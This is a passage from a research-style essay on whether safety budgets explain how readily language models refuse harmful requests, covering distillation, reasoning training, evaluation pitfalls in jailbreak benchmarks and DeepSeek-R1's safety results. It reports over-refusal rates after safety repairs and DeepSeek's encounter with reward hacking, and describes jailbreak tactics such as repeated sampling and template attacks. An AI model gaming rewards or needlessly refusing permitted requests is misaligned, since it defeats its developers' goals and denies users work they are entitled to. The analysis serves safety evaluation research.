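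*DART* (2026) reports the same failure in a different task, in which a student model learned when to treat demographic groups differently. The student picked up the teacher's reasoning but not the restraint that had kept the teacher's answers safe. The paper suggests that distillation passes on explicit task knowledge but can lose habits that don't appear in the training examples. These losses aren't universal. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled reasoning models gave slightly more toxic answers to harmless prompts than ordinary assistants did (20% against 18%), but in one privacy attack they leaked information half as often.

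A student model can learn to refuse if its training data includes harmful requests and the teacher's refusals of them. STAR-1 used this approach, with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. But a student may also copy its teacher's mistakes. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, complied with only 3.1% of jailbreaks, yet its students became noticeably less safe. The paper suggests that distillation amplified the teacher's small faults, although any fine-tuning might have caused some of the decline.

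Students can also inherit excessive caution. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) used 6,000 requests, half of them harmful, to study how a student's refusals approach its teacher's. With one wording of the prompt, the Gemma teacher refused 32% of harmless requests and the student 10%, so copying the teacher perfectly would have made the student about three times as likely to refuse them. With a different wording, the teacher refused 12% and the student 19.5%.

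Developers also make models cheaper to run by compressing them, storing each weight with fewer bits. Evidence on how this affects refusals is limited. Fraser and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which compression to 2 bits made models more vulnerable than compression to 4 or 8 bits. Two bits allow only four values per weight, so compression this severe could easily damage other abilities too.

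### What repair costs

Restoring a reasoning model's refusals takes few examples and little computing time, but it can undo much of what the reasoning training achieved. Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 safety examples that had either a short, fixed chain of thought followed by a flat refusal or a long chain of thought about the request. The reasoning score is the average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science.

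| Version of the Qwen 32B model | Harmful answers | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 17% | 41% |
| After reasoning training | 60% | 63% |
| Repaired with short refusals | 1% | 32% |
| Repaired with long reasoning | 31% | 56% |

Each repair took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors. The short refusals worked almost perfectly on harmful requests but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before any reasoning training, presumably because it had learned to think briefly about everything. The longer examples preserved most of the reasoning but fixed only about half of the problem. For the model trained on LIMO, they didn't help (30% before and 31% after).

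A developer that markets a model on its mathematics scores might well reject either repair, whatever its safety budget. But the loss depends on the examples. Training on STAR-1's 1,000 examples lowered other distilled models' reasoning scores by only about 1%. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) compares methods on models distilled from R1. In its tests, fine-tuning on SafeChain, the collection from which Huang and colleagues took their long examples, lowered accuracy by about 20%. A method designed to reactivate the model's suppressed refusals preserved reasoning better and brought harmful answers close to zero on two tests.

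Who writes the safety examples also affects how much ability a model loses. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), models trained on examples they had written themselves lost less reasoning ability than models trained on examples from outside teachers of similar size. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that a model loses less when it first rephrases the examples in its own words. *ThinkSafe* also found that removing the chains of thought from the examples usually made the trained model less safe, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues saw with short refusals. Using a weak teacher can save money but leave the student much less useful. When *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) used a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights to teach safety to a Qwen assistant with 14 billion, the assistant lost about half of its general usefulness.

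Repairing refusals can also cause over-refusal, which reasoning tests don't detect. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* reports that a distilled Qwen model refused 1.6% of one set of harmless but alarming questions before repair, 36% after training on STAR-1, and 41% after repair with another method. A developer who tested only mathematics and harmful requests would have concluded that the STAR-1 repair had almost no downside.

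Prevention looks easier than any of these repairs. Yong and Bach retrained the 7-billion-weight Qwen assistant on the same 1,000 reasoning examples, this time with 50 of STAR-1's safety examples mixed in. Harmful answers to plain requests fell from 80% to 5%, and reasoning scores didn't drop. The same method lowered a Llama model's rate from 82% to 8%. About a third of the Qwen model's safe answers still had excuses in the chain of thought, but the model refused anyway. The main evaluation didn't cover over-refusal, so some of this improvement may have come from the models refusing more requests in general, including harmless ones.

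### Spending at the wrong stage

Reasoning training adds to the cost of a model, so in these experiments refusals became weaker while total spending on training rose. This supports the view that the kind of training matters more than the size of the budget, although the experiments mostly involve models whose makers did no safety training afterwards. Large developers commonly do some, and Huang and colleagues point out that even DeepSeek gave R1 a final stage of training for helpfulness and harmlessness. The experiments measure what happens when a developer leaves that step out, but not how often companies do so.

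Preventing the loss of refusals to plain requests is cheap enough for a student project, since it takes only 50 borrowed examples. This supports the cheap-refusal view. Jailbreaks are harder to defend against. After training on the same 50 examples, the repaired Qwen and Llama models still gave harmful answers to 20% and 25% of the prompts in a varied jailbreak collection. Using all 1,000 STAR-1 examples lowered the Llama figure only to 21%. A more elaborate method reached 11%, and Yong and Bach concluded that safety training has to include adversarial requests as well as plain ones. Finding adversarial requests is the expensive work that supporters of the effort view emphasise.

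Safety training also has to be repeated, as the effort view predicts. Every business that adapts an open-weight model has to redo it or accept weaker refusals. A provider that runs the fine-tuning can do this work for its customers. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, at $17 to $38 a run, the model became less likely to give harmful answers, probably because OpenAI had added safeguards during or after the training.

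## Why comparisons between developers' models can mislead

Suppose a rich developer's model gives harmful answers to 20% of testers' requests and a poor developer's model does so for 60%. Safety spending could explain the gap, but so could differences in the filters around the models, the developers' policies, the base models, the number of attempts testers made, or the judge used to score the answers. In published tests, several of these factors have shifted results by more than 40 percentage points.

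In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must represent the same kind of quantity, and each test must measure that quantity accurately. They note that nobody would accept a medical study that compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. They found that well-known jailbreak studies make similar comparisons.

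### Filters around the model

Testers usually reach a hosted model through its provider's filters but run a downloaded model without any. If filters stop half of the harmful answers, a model that would have answered 60% of harmful requests scores 30%, even though its trained refusals are the same. This favours hosted models, and many of the richest developers offer their best models only as hosted services, so readers can easily mistake the effect of filters for the effect of spending on refusal training.

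Testers can't always tell which safeguard stopped a request. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) points out that a hosted service may use a separate classifier to trigger a refusal. It recommends that companies publish test results from before and after they add safeguards. The paper defines a model without safeguards as one that refuses nothing, so the difference between the two results combines the effects of trained refusals and filters. Judging refusal training requires a third result, for the trained model with its filters off. DeepSeek and OpenAI have published such results for some of their models, but outsiders can't switch off a provider's filters. Without a developer's help, the cleanest comparison is between open-weight models that the testers run themselves.

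### What the developer meant to refuse

Some refusal tests include requests that the developer never meant its model to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 requests that another team had written to match 16 categories of use that large providers forbid. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which the policies allow on any reasonable reading. In the political category, they found that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Jailbreaks had succeeded more than 80% of the time in this category on two OpenAI models, and the other team had presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's own rules.

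Requests involving copyright can also make comparisons misleading. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave small open-weight models 876 requests from two common benchmarks, 20 times each. The models fully complied with the 112 copyright requests 46% of the time, and their answers to most of these requests varied from run to run. Copyright requests make up 13% of the collection, so they add almost six percentage points to the overall compliance rate. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the categories are rough.

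Mismatches like these make a permissive developer look careless. Testers can avoid most of the problem by using only requests that every developer in the comparison forbids and reporting each category separately. But a developer short of money might write a narrower policy because it can't afford to train and test for more kinds of harm. Leaving out requests that only some developers forbid would then hide part of the budget's effect on refusals.

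### What the developer started from

The same safety training can work much better on one base model than on another, as Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found with Llama and Qwen. Before the extra training, the larger models in both families were safer, but once it began, a model's safety depended more on its family than on its size.

Pretraining data is one possible cause. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 1.7 billion weights on different versions of a large web collection. For the safer version, they had another model rewrite harmful passages so that the text explained the harm. They also turned the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses, and into short pieces of moral education. All the models then got nearly the same post-training, including safety examples. The table shows attack success rates. The first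 column comes from a different test, designed for base models, so rates should be compared only within a column.

| Pretraining | Base model | After safety fine-tuning | After further training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safer version | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safer version with warning tags, plus a search that avoids text the model links to them | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

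After harmless mathematics training, the model pretrained on ordinary text gave harmful answers far more often than the other two, although its developers had spent just as much on safety fine-tuning. Testers who saw only the middle column would conclude that the three models were about equally safe.

Simply removing harmful text didn't help. A model pretrained only on the safest passages reached 43.8% after the mathematics training, which was worse than the model pretrained on everything. Maini and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had never learned how to respond to harmful material. Meta's experience with less filtered data for Llama 2 is consistent with this.

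Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, kept the data sources and post-training fixed and changed only when the rewritten safety material entered pretraining. The models read 600 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in total. With ordinary sampling, the base models that first saw the material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest, and those that never saw it were the least safe. Starting later meant the models saw less of the material overall, so in this experiment more safety data didn't always produce a safer base model.

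Some base models learn to refuse more easily than others, which can make a developer appear to have spent more or less on safety than it did. Spending figures can also mislead, because a company could easily book some safety work as pretraining, such as the rewriting by Maini and colleagues that produced about 100 billion tokens of text. To control for the base model, testers can compare assistants that different developers have built on the same open-weight base. They can also fine-tune every model on the same harmless data and retest it, which would expose differences like those in the last column of the table.

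### How hard the testers tried

Suppose one tester makes 100 attempts at each request on model A, which yields to 2% of attempts. Another makes 20 attempts at each request on model B, which yields to 5%. If *p* is the chance of success per attempt and *k* is the number of attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Model A's attack success rate is therefore 87% and model B's is 64%. Model B is two and a half times as likely to yield to any single attempt, yet it looks safer. With equal numbers of attempts, the order is right:

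| Model | Chance per attempt | After 20 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 33% | 87% |
| B | 5% | 64% | 99% |

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that every request has the same chance of success, but neither is quite true in practice. If model A always yields to two requests in a hundred and never to the others, it yields to 2% of attempts on average, but its attack success rate stays at 2% however many times the tester tries each request. An attacker who learns from failed attempts can do better than the formula predicts.

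Repeating the same harmful request can greatly increase the measured success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, gave an old Llama 2 model 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. With 100 answers per request, the judge that checked whether answers were specific and convincing counted at least one success for half of the requests. One of the researchers read the answers and put the figure at about 42%. If every request had the same chance of success, a 0.7% chance per answer would be enough to reach 50%.

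Chouldechova and colleagues found an unequal comparison of this kind in a published paper, which had reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The paper scored the new attack on the best of 392 answers to each request, but the older one on a single answer. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also took a model that another study had rated among the safest and gave it each plain request 50 times, using settings that made its answers unusually varied. They got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the other study had reached 88%, though with a different judge.

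The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on one model, an attack that trailed another by 32 points led it by 50 after they changed how many answers each could collect. They also cut the number of separate searches one of the attacks could run, so the answer limit may not explain the whole reversal.

Open-weight models are likely to face more determined testing than hosted ones. Testers can query a downloaded model as often as they like and use its weights to adapt their attacks. Providers of hosted models may cut testers off. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) left hosted models out of its experiments partly because harmful queries had frequently led to account suspensions. A fair comparison would use the same attacks, the same number of attempts and equal effort to adapt each attack for every model, and would include the success rate at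 several numbers of attempts. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) also recommends reporting how far an attack's best result exceeds its average across settings, and the share of requests that got an unsafe answer under at least one setting.

### Who decides what counts as harmful

Most large tests use a model as the judge because people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues compared their judge, Llama Guard 3, with five human raters. Excluding answers that raters marked as uncertain, the judge agreed with the raters 77.67% of the time, and the raters agreed with one another 75.48% of the time. Agreement among the raters was harder to reach if it required all three people who read an answer to agree, but the judge still seems to have been about as reliable as another person. The low agreement among the raters also suggests that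 they had somewhat different ideas of harm, which no automatic judge can fix. The judge and the raters agreed less on misinformation than on weapons or cybercrime.

Agreement of 78% might be good enough for ranking models if the judge made the same errors on all of them. Let *a* be the true share of harmful answers, *t* the share of those that the judge flags, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is then

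*ta* + *f*(1 − *a*).

If *t* and *f* are the same for two models, the judge's errors shrink the gap between their scores but usually keep the models in the right order. If the errors differ, two equally safe models can get different scores. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly, but one model scores 46% and the other 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second model. If both models gave harmful answers only 2% of the time, the same error rates would produce scores of 17% and 31%, and nearly all the flagged answers would be harmless.

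In practice, judges' error rates differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's typical safe responses for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people label 6,642 answers from four open-weight models, then checked four automatic judges against the labels. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than chance. With plain requests, one judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1's answers and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. These figures exaggerate the problem for ordinary testing, because people labelled only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful. This excluded most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to classify.

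Judge errors add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a model that gives 100 harmless answers to a request has a 63% chance of being recorded as jailbroken. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success relied on a very large number of attempts, and its success was the lowest after correction for false alarms.

The crudest judges only search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count an attack as successful if they find none. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks in less common languages, and by this method 96% succeeded. When a judge model evaluated the answers, the rate was 2.7%. In a set of 50 answers from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor any help.

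Testers can correct for a judge's errors by having people label a sample of each model's answers without knowing which model wrote them. Averaging several judges isn't reliable, because judges often make the same mistakes. The human-labeled sample has to include answers that the judge marked harmless, or testers can't find what it missed. They can then estimate *t* and *f* for each model and calculate the true rate as (measured rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*). In the example above, this gives 50% for both models.

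### Refusing, answering safely and failing to answer

If a model is asked for a fake bank message and instead gives advice on recognising fraud, its response may fail a test that counts refusals but will pass one that counts harmful answers.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, measured both how often models complied with harmful requests and how often their answers were harmful. They fine-tuned four small assistants on harmless data and gave them 1,840 harmful requests. After training on general instructions, the models generally complied more often than they gave harmful answers, so some of their compliant answers were safe. For the smallest Llama model, harmful answers became rarer between the first and fifth rounds of training while compliance generally rose, so whether the model seemed to become safer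 depended on which measure was used. The choice of requests also affected the results. After mathematics training, a larger Llama model looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another.

Some of the fine-tuned models could no longer answer properly. A Qwen model trained on multiple-choice science questions responded to many safety questions with a single letter. Llama Guard marked many of these responses as unsafe, and its harmful rate for the version with the best science score was 49%, up from 27% before fine-tuning. A more accurate judge would have marked the single letters as harmless because they contain no useful information, but then the model would have looked safe only because it couldn't write an answer.

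This second kind of error can be large. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models that operate a phone for the user. Each test put the model at a risky moment, such as a payment screen when the user has only asked to download a song. The safe action is to check with the user. A small model called AutoGLM took the unsafe action in 9.5% of cases, slightly less often than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (10.4%). But AutoGLM took the safe action in 19% of cases, compared with 62% for Gemini, and in the remaining 71.5% it did nothing useful. When AutoGLM took either the safe or the unsafe action, it took the unsafe one a third of the time, compared with about 14% for Gemini.

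Text models can also seem safe because they fail to give a usable answer. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, examined harmless responses from four small models that had to answer in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40% were real refusals. In 51.5%, the model either said it had trouble with the language or produced something unusable. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) found that, among models that read images, those that understood the requests better also gave more harmful answers, so some of the others had probably seemed safe only because they hadn't understood.

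If the judge scores responses accurately, a weak model looks safer than it is when it tries to comply with a harmful request but lacks the ability. Cheap models are often weak, so this could hide the harm done by a small safety budget or make an expensive model look worse than it is. Testers can check for this by giving each model harmless tasks of similar difficulty in the same format. They should also count safe, harmful and useless responses separately.

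### Language, system prompts, sampling and sample size

The language of a test can favour either side of a comparison. Nawal and colleagues gave ten models harmful requests that included the address of a web page, and recorded whether each model agreed to fetch it. On average, the models agreed to 47% of requests in English and 67% in six other languages. Once they had fetched the page, the four models available only as hosted services gave harmful answers more often when the request wasn't in English, while the four smallest models did so less often. A comparison should test every model in the same languages and include harmless tasks that show whether each model can use those languages.

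A system prompt is a set of instructions that a provider or tester places before the conversation. Translating only this prompt and the tool descriptions made the four hosted models fetch pages for harmful requests 6 to 12 percentage points more often. A prompt that stresses safety would presumably make a model look better. Testers should therefore use the same prompt throughout and check whether a hosted service adds its own.

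Most models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Larsen ran each request 20 times, and between 18% and 28% of requests, depending on the model, didn't get the same verdict every time. For Llama 3.1, 5% of verdicts changed between runs at the lowest temperature, compared with 24% at the highest. A single run can make one model look better than another by luck, so testers should fix the temperature and run each request several times.

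Chance affects results more when samples are small. If 25 of 50 requests succeed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 63%. Two models with rates near 50%, each tested on its own random set of 50 requests, have to differ by about 20 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 400 requests each, about 7 points would be enough. Using the same requests for both models helps, but repeating those 50 doesn't make them more representative of what users might ask.

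### A comparison that would isolate spending

Even a test with all these controls couldn't measure the effect of safety spending if it used total training cost as a proxy. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues put the computing cost of pretraining a large model at tens of millions of dollars. If a developer that spends $50 million on a model raises its safety budget from $50,000 to $500,000, the total rises by less than 1%, which a slight fall in the price of computing time would offset.

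Models that cost about the same to train can also differ greatly in safety. Maini and colleagues used the same model size and training set-up for ordinary and safer pretraining, so the costs should have been similar, apart from preparing the data. After the mathematics training, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against the model with ordinary pretraining and 23% of the time against the one with safer pretraining.

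A direct test would vary the safety budget and nothing else. Organisers could give twelve teams the same base model, general training data, deadline and written policy on what to refuse. They would then randomly assign each team a safety budget of $1,000, $10,000 or $100,000, with four teams at each level. The teams would decide how to divide the money between examples, red-teaming and computing time, as real developers do. Because the budgets were assigned at random, more careful or skilful teams would be no more likely to get more money. The budgets would total $444,000, a small fraction of the cost of pretraining a large model.

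The organisers would put all twelve models through the same later training and test them without filters, using the same attacks, the same number of attempts and a judge whose errors they had measured for each model. They would also measure over-refusal and general ability. If attack success fell steadily as budgets rose, that would support the effort view much more strongly than any comparison between companies can. If the models with the smallest budgets did as well as those with the largest, that would support the cheap-refusal view, at least for budgets in this range and for teams that can borrow public safety data. With four teams per budget level, the experiment could detect only a large effect. Adding teams with the same budgets but half the time could show whether rushing a release does damage that more money can't prevent.

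## What DeepSeek and later open-weight models show

Without such an experiment, people who argue about safety budgets usually cite DeepSeek-R1. The model was cheap to train and easy to jailbreak, but a far more expensive model did about as badly in the same test. DeepSeek has since published enough about R1 and V3 to make it unlikely that low spending on post-training as a whole explains R1's weakness to jailbreaks, but it hasn't published what it spent on safety. Tests of later open-weight models from China show that refusals vary a great deal by developer and subject, though few of these tests compare one model's trained refusals with another's.

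### The Cisco test

In January 2025, the Cisco and University of Pennsylvania researchers ran an automated jailbreaking program against six models, using 50 requests drawn at random from the 400 in HarmBench, and had people check the jailbreaks it found. R1 gave a harmful answer to all 50 requests. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, did so for 48 (96%), and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview for 13 (26%). According to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*, the models other than R1 and o1 had rates between 36% and 96%. A reader commenting under Cisco's post gave the rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o as 86%.

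Fifty requests is a small sample, so the rates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 93% to 100% for R1, from 86% to nearly 100% for Llama, and from 15% to 40% for o1-preview. R1 was clearly easier to jailbreak than o1-preview, but the test can't show whether it was easier to jailbreak than Llama. If every model got the same 50 requests, R1 answered two that Llama didn't and seven that GPT-4o didn't. Two equally weak models that differed on two requests would split two to none half the time, but if they differed on seven, they would split seven to none less than 2% of the time. R1 was therefore probably somewhat weaker than GPT-4o.

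Llama took about ten times as much computing to train as DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts the totals at 30.84 million processor hours for Llama and 2.788 million for DeepSeek-V3. Meta also used faster processors. A small training budget therefore can't explain Llama's result, even if it explains R1's.

Cisco suspected that DeepSeek's training methods, including reinforcement learning and chains of thought, had weakened its safeguards. But o1-preview also reasons in a chain of thought, and it had the lowest attack success rate of the six models, so teaching a model to reason doesn't have to leave it defenceless. OpenAI's filters may have blocked some of the attacks, because outsiders could reach o1-preview only through OpenAI's service.

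The test compared six models from five companies and did not vary any company's budget. The models also differed in nearly everything that can distort a comparison between developers. The result is good evidence that R1 was easy to jailbreak in January 2025, but very weak evidence about the cause.

### What the $6 million paid for

The $6 million that Cisco quoted for R1 is close to the total from DeepSeek's own figures. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 processor hours for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. R1 skipped V3's post-training and had its own, which took 147,000 hours, or $294,000. This brings the total for R1 to about $5.86 million.

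This total covers only processor time, priced at rental rates. DeepSeek left out its earlier research and trial runs, and the total includes no wages for annotators or human red-teamers.

DeepSeek may not have been short of money. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes its chief executive as saying that "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips. This is weak evidence, because a company is unlikely to admit that it lacks money. But if he was right, DeepSeek was short of processor time, which would have limited reinforcement learning and automated red-teaming more than safety fine-tuning.

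### DeepSeek's own tests

DeepSeek published its safety report in September 2025, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Its testers wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. For the jailbreak test, they combined these questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates. A version of GPT-4o classified each answer as unsafe, safe or a rejection, and its classifications matched people's on more than 95% of a sample. The table shows the percentages of each model's answers that were unsafe or rejections. The rest were safe answers that engaged with the question.

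| Model | Plain: unsafe | Plain: rejected | Jailbreak: unsafe | Jailbreak: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 | 5.4 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
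| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |

On plain requests, R1 without its filter was only slightly worse than GPT-4o. Jailbreaks more than tripled R1's unsafe rate, to 85.9%, and roughly doubled V3's. Once jailbroken, R1 hardly ever refused. Its unsafe rate was still lower than the 100% Cisco found, probably because Cisco's program kept searching for a jailbreak that worked on each request, while DeepSeek used ready-made templates at random.

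DeepSeek tested rival models with whatever filters their providers ran, so the fair comparison for a hosted model such as Claude or o1 is R1 with its filter. With that filter, R1 had the lowest unsafe rate under jailbreaks of any model except V3. Cisco had ranked R1 last of six models, but DeepSeek was testing its own service, including the filter.

If R1 gave much the same answers with the filter on as with it off, the filter stopped 95% of the unsafe answers to jailbreaks but only 66% of those to plain requests. That would explain the odd result that R1 with its filter was safer against jailbreaks than against plain requests. A long jailbreak template probably contains more of the filter's keywords than a short question. The filter reuses V3, so it needed no new training.

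DeepSeek wrote the questions, collected the jailbreaks and built the filter, so the filter may suit these attacks unusually well. The filter also raised R1's rejection rate on plain questions from 6% to 27%. The questions were all about risky subjects, so these rejections weren't necessarily needless. But Claude had a similar unsafe rate to o1 while rejecting less than 4% of plain questions, compared with o1's 50%, so a low rate of harmful answers doesn't require so many rejections.

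### Song lyrics and visible reasoning

R1's worst result on any public benchmark in DeepSeek's report was on HarmBench. R1 scored 35.0 out of 100 for safety without the filter and 89.3 with it. V3 scored 67.0 without the filter, and the four rivals scored between 72.7 and 84.0 with their own filters.

Copyright requests, which DeepSeek blamed for R1's low HarmBench score, can explain only part of it. HarmBench's 400 text requests include 100 about copyright. If DeepSeek used all 400, a score of 35% means that R1 failed on 260 of them. Even if it failed on every copyright request, it also failed on 160 of the other 300, or 53%.

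A larger part of the explanation is that R1 shows its reasoning. When DeepSeek hid the chain of thought so that the judge read only the final answer, R1's score rose from 35.0 to 58.0, and the gap between R1 and V3 shrank from 32 points to 9. In many cases, then, R1 apparently wrote something harmful in its reasoning but not in its final answer. If every copyright request is counted as a failure, R1 with its reasoning hidden would have failed only 68 of the other 300 requests, or 23%, close to its rate on DeepSeek's own plain questions.

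That is the most favourable reading for DeepSeek, but it applies only to people who never see the reasoning, and anyone who runs the downloaded model can read all of it. The result also matters for any comparison between a reasoning model and an ordinary assistant, because a judge who reads the chain of thought can fail the reasoning model for either its reasoning or its answer. DeepSeek didn't report its jailbreak test with the reasoning hidden, so some of the gap between 85.9% and 36.4% may come from judging the reasoning as well as the answer.

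### R1 against V3

R1 and V3 share a base model, so they offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison in any developer's published figures. DeepSeek tested both without filters, using the same questions and the same judge.

R1's post-training took 147,000 processor hours, 29 times V3's 5,000. Of these, 101,000 went into R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone and then supplied worked examples for R1. Without R1-Zero, R1's post-training still took 46,000 hours, nine times V3's.

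The true ratio is probably smaller. V3's fine-tuning included solutions to mathematics and coding problems from an early internal version of R1, and the 5,000 hours may well leave out the hours spent making that version. V3 is also an imperfect example of a model without reasoning training, because it had some training on R1's reasoning, although DeepSeek trained it on shorter and tidier versions of the solutions.

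Still, R1 was much worse than V3 at resisting jailbreaks even though more was spent on its post-training, so too little total spending on post-training can't explain its weakness. In a sense, the extra spending did harm, because it went to reasoning training, which in controlled experiments often weakens refusals by itself.

The pattern across subjects fits that explanation fairly well. On plain questions about discrimination, R1 and V3 gave unsafe answers equally often (about 20%). On questions about illegal activity, R1 gave unsafe answers 28.9% of the time and V3 17.3%, and on questions about harming people the rates were 32.5% and 17.5%. Questions of the last two kinds probably ask for a plan or a method more often, and reasoning training rewards finding a method. When DeepSeek translated its questions into 50 languages, the two models did about equally well without filters, with R1 scoring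 74.2% of the possible points and V3 75.3%. Any effect the extra training had on R1 appeared mostly under attack.

None of this evidence tests the effect of spending on safety. If DeepSeek had spent $200,000 on safety data and red-teaming for V3 and $20,000 for R1, the published figures would be the same, and the effort view would explain the result.

### How much safety training R1 received

DeepSeek used a substantial amount of safety data for R1. According to the main paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company collected 106,000 prompts with model-generated answers, labelled each answer safe or unsafe under written guidelines, and trained a reward model to distinguish the two. Meta used about as many safety examples for Llama 2-Chat, and most of the curves for safety data flatten at only a few thousand. R1's safety reward model scored the chain of thought as well as the final answer.

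The paper doesn't say whether people or models did the labelling. If people did it at a minute per item, it would have taken almost 1,800 hours. At $15 an hour, that labour would have cost about $26,500, more than twice the $10,000 that DeepSeek reports for all of V3's post-training. The $10,000 covers only processor hours, which are a poor guide to the effort spent on labelling.

But the 106,000 labelled answers were used to train the reward model, and R1 learned from them only indirectly. The supplement lists 12,000 harmlessness questions for reinforcement learning, along with 66,000 general questions and about 80,000 on mathematics, coding, science and logic. DeepSeek used the safety and helpfulness rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training. An earlier stage used 32 questions per step. If the final stage did the same, R1 was trained on 12,800 questions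 of all kinds in those 400 steps, so it can't have been trained on many of the harmlessness questions.

About 1,000 of the questions concerned safety if DeepSeek drew them in proportion to its whole collection, or about 2,000 if it drew only on the general and harmlessness questions. R1 would have generated 16 answers to each, so the reward model would have scored roughly 16,000 to 32,000 answers. This rough estimate suggests that R1's training on safety questions was limited compared with the data DeepSeek had prepared for it.

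DeepSeek stopped after 400 steps because it found that longer training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing what the scores are supposed to measure. Price wasn't the reason. In DeepSeek's published example, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems. More processor time wouldn't have solved this, but a better reward model might have, and building one could have taken more money or better ideas. The decision also resembles the safety tax, since DeepSeek was protecting R1's reasoning from the training stage meant to make it helpful and harmless.

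R1's fine-tuning may also have included safety examples. DeepSeek fine-tuned it on about 805,000 examples, of which 178,000 were general and the rest covered mathematics, code, science and logic. The company doesn't say how many of the general examples involved refusals. For V3, it reports 1.5 million fine-tuning examples in total and again gives no number for safety. Nobody outside DeepSeek can therefore tell which model had more safety training, which is the most important comparison for the budget question.

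The smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 had less safety training. DeepSeek trained them on the same 805,000 examples it used for R1 but left out reinforcement learning, so they were never trained with the safety reward. DeepSeek says it wanted to show how well distillation worked and would leave reinforcement learning to other researchers. Five of the six models also appear to have started as base models, which rarely refuse requests, and only the largest from a finished assistant. A distilled model that answers harmful requests may therefore never have learned to refuse them.

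There is even less information on red-teaming. The safety report describes tests of the finished model, and at least some of them came after its release in January 2025. For example, DeepSeek took several benchmark results from a public leaderboard that April. The report therefore can't show how much DeepSeek tested R1 before release, or whether it fixed any problems the testers found. DeepSeek describes R1's safety without the filter as "moderate" and recommends that anyone who builds a service on the model add a similar filter. A company that was satisfied with moderate refusals, because it expected filters to catch the harmful responses that remained, would produce a model much like R1 whatever its budget.

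### The American government's test of DeepSeek

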